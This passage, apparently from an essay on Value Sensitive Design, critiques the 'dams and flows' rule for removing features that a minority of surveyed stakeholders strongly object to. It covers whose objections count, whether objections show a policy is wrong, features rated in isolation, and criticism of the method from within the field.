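Suppose 8% of engineers strongly object to letting colleagues rate each other's posts. If the objectors are newcomers who fear ridicule, the value dams rule protects people who would lose a majority vote. If they are senior engineers whose old code would get poor ratings, it protects people who already have a lot of influence, and everyone else goes on reusing bad code. The percentage is the same in both cases, so the rule doesn't distinguish between them. The rule also favors existing arrangements, because it treats leaving a feature out as the safe choice.

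VSD's founders would reply that an objection should start a search for another design. Kegalle, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services*, restate this advice, telling designers to treat value conflicts as constraints within a design space, not as binary choices. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* gives an example from Finland. Researchers studying a plan to put solar technology on a heritage site at Aalto University expected an irresolvable conflict between preservation and ecological modernization. After testing several prototypes, they found a possible compromise, a version with "subtle visibility". Code Coop's designers could similarly have shown ratings only to the author of a post.

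This reply works when another design exists and the team has time to find it. Otherwise someone has to decide whether the 8% should prevail, and the answer depends on who those people are and what they stand to lose. The team can learn some of this by breaking down the objections by role and seniority before it removes anything.

### Does an objection show that something is wrong?

A survey can show that 10% of engineers strongly object to a policy, but not that the policy is unfair. People harmed by an unfair policy may not object to it if they are used to it.

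Noëmi Manders-Huits made a general version of this criticism in 2011, when she argued that VSD has no ethical theory to justify its choices. As quoted in *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025), she thought it could not distinguish genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims". In *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design*, the philosopher Atay Kozlovski applies the criticism to dams and flows. Designers who rely on survey answers risk the naturalistic fallacy, which here means assuming that designers ought to do what stakeholders prefer.

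One remedy is to add a theory. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (Jacobs, 2020) uses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of the capabilities people need, and *Design Patterns for the Common Good* uses virtue ethics. *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies* (2026) offers a general method for building such variants. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* proposes the smaller change of identifying the moral values first and counting other wants, such as user satisfaction, only in trade-offs.

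VSD's founders declined to choose an ethical theory because, in words that Cociancig and Heuer quote, moral discourse is "rife with disagreement". A team whose members disagree about ethics can therefore still use the method, which is an advantage in a company. Adopting a theory doesn't always resolve conflicts between values. Kozlovski discusses a framework for healthcare robots that draws on care ethics and has four basic values: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. If one robot is more attentive and another more competent, designers can't work out from the theory which to build.

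Kozlovski suggests a different remedy. Suppose that one nuclear reactor is more secure and another more sustainable. There is no fixed rate for trading security against sustainability, so it may be that neither reactor is better overall, yet they are too different to be exactly equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par". Reasons don't settle which to choose, but a group can choose rationally by committing itself to one, for example because it wants to be a green community. Stakeholders' preferences then show what the group is committed to. An unacceptably insecure option would not reach this stage, because designers would already have a decisive reason to reject it.

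This gives the survey a defensible role, but it supports flows better than dams. If every remaining option is morally acceptable, it is hard to see why 8% who strongly dislike one should overrule a majority committed to it. Strong objections matter more at the earlier stage, as evidence of harms the designers have overlooked. If an engineer explains that search logs would show her manager what she doesn't know, that is a reason against keeping them, even if nobody else raises it.

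### Whose objections count?

The results also depend on who receives the survey. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) tests VSD's definition of a stakeholder on software that predicts whether a convicted person will reoffend. Judges use the predictions in sentencing, so they are direct stakeholders. The owner of a for-profit prison qualifies as an indirect stakeholder, because overestimates of that risk would send more people to prison and increase profits. But most people would object to giving the owner's view weight in a discussion of values.

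The definition also seems to leave out a legislator who makes policy about the software but neither uses it nor is personally affected by it. One could argue that legislators are affected indirectly, through the voters they depend on, so Ajmani and colleagues imagine a "divine alien legislator" whom the people of Earth have legitimately elected. It lives light-years away, and nothing on Earth can affect it. If its view should still count, then legitimate authority matters as well as using the software or being affected by it.

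The prison owner is the greater problem for dams and flows. If owners made up a tenth of the people surveyed, they could remove a feature that reduced needless imprisonment.

Ajmani and colleagues try two changes. The first is to count only people to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation, which excludes the prison owner. They think this also includes the alien, because it was elected, but that doesn't quite follow, since having authority over a system is different from having a claim on it. The second draws on critical race theory and gives priority to people from marginalized groups. The view of a previously convicted person from a racial minority would then outweigh the prison owner's. A team using dams and flows could do something similar by counting such a group's answers separately, so a larger group can't dilute them. Both changes require a moral judgment before the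 survey begins, which is close to what Manders-Huits wanted.

Even with a good definition, a team can overlook people who never touch the system. To find them, Kegalle and colleagues analyzed three months of e-scooter trips in Melbourne. A high share began or ended within 10 meters of a footpath, so the researchers prioritized pedestrians, along with cyclists. They interviewed six riders, six pedestrians, six cyclists, four council representatives and one employee of a scooter company. They also identified residents near busy parking spots as sometimes affected, but interviewed no one as a resident. A team with a code repository could similarly trace which products contain reused code and survey the people who maintain those products.

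Once a team has identified all the stakeholders, it has to decide how much weight to give each group's answers. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) notes that it is hard to select and weight a community's values fairly and transparently. Dams and flows gives every respondent equal weight by default, so a group with few members or a low response rate has little influence unless the team corrects for it.

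### Features rated separately, before anyone has used them

Engineers rate options one at a time but use them together. They might accept a count of how often each project reuses a routine, and also accept a public list of who works on each project. Neither feature would be a dam by itself, but together they identify the borrower whenever a project has only one programmer.

Five optional features allow 32 versions of the system, so asking about every combination is impractical. The team can instead build a mock-up with the features that remain after the survey and ask people about the whole system. VSD's founders present dams and flows as one of 14 methods, and value-oriented mock-ups are another. The role-play in Sadek's third activity serves a similar purpose.

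People may also change their minds once they use a system. One e-scooter rider told Kegalle and colleagues that scooters had annoyed her when she was cycling, before she started riding one. A survey taken before she switched might have recorded her as an objector. Even when people agree about values, a design can still fall short. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), a paper on school assignment algorithms, points out that a technology can support a value in theory and fail to uphold it in practice.

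The usual reply is that VSD is iterative, so the team can ask again after release, but this seems to be rare in practice. Only one of the 37 studies that Cociancig and Heuer reviewed reported repeating any phase of the design. Asking again is also better at correcting the inclusion of a harmful feature than the removal of a useful one. People who run into the harm can complain, but nobody gets to try the removed feature, so the engineers who objected to it have no new experience to change their minds. A small trial with volunteers would help if the feature affects only the people who try it.

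In *The Need for Deployment Norms in Value Sensitive Data-Sharing Infrastructures*, van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues question whether VSD can guide the binding decisions that governments make before they deploy data-sharing systems. These decisions can be much more difficult to revisit than a company's decision to add a checkbox, because the government may have built its rules into the infrastructure.

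### Criticism from inside the field

Some of the criticism comes from people close to VSD. Friedman and Hendry write that no one has contributed as much to the approach as Alan Borning. In *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012), he and Michael Muller argued that VSD overclaims. They objected to its emphasis on universal values and to the authority it gave researchers to decide what matters. They wanted VSD researchers to acknowledge cultural differences, give participants more of a voice and make their own judgments explicit.

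For dams and flows, this would mean publishing who wrote the list of options, who set the threshold and why, and what the objectors said in their own words. Without these details, readers who see a percentage can mistake the researchers' choices for the stakeholders' judgment.

Borning and Manders-Huits were among the 41 participants at the 2016 Leiden workshop on the grand challenges for VSD. The list published in 2021 includes accounting for power, evaluating VSD and dealing with value tensions. All three challenges apply to dams and flows. The threshold gives power to whoever can assemble enough objectors, little comparative evidence supports the rule, and a team that removes an option may leave the underlying tension in place.

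VSD's founders describe their aim as "progress, not perfection". It is reasonable not to expect a flawless method, but this aim requires some way to recognize progress, and Sadek and colleagues say that the lack of a standard measure of value-sensitivity was one of their main difficulties. As a simpler test, researchers could give two design teams the same survey answers, have one use dams and flows and the other a majority vote, and compare who is still using each system a year later and who has stopped.
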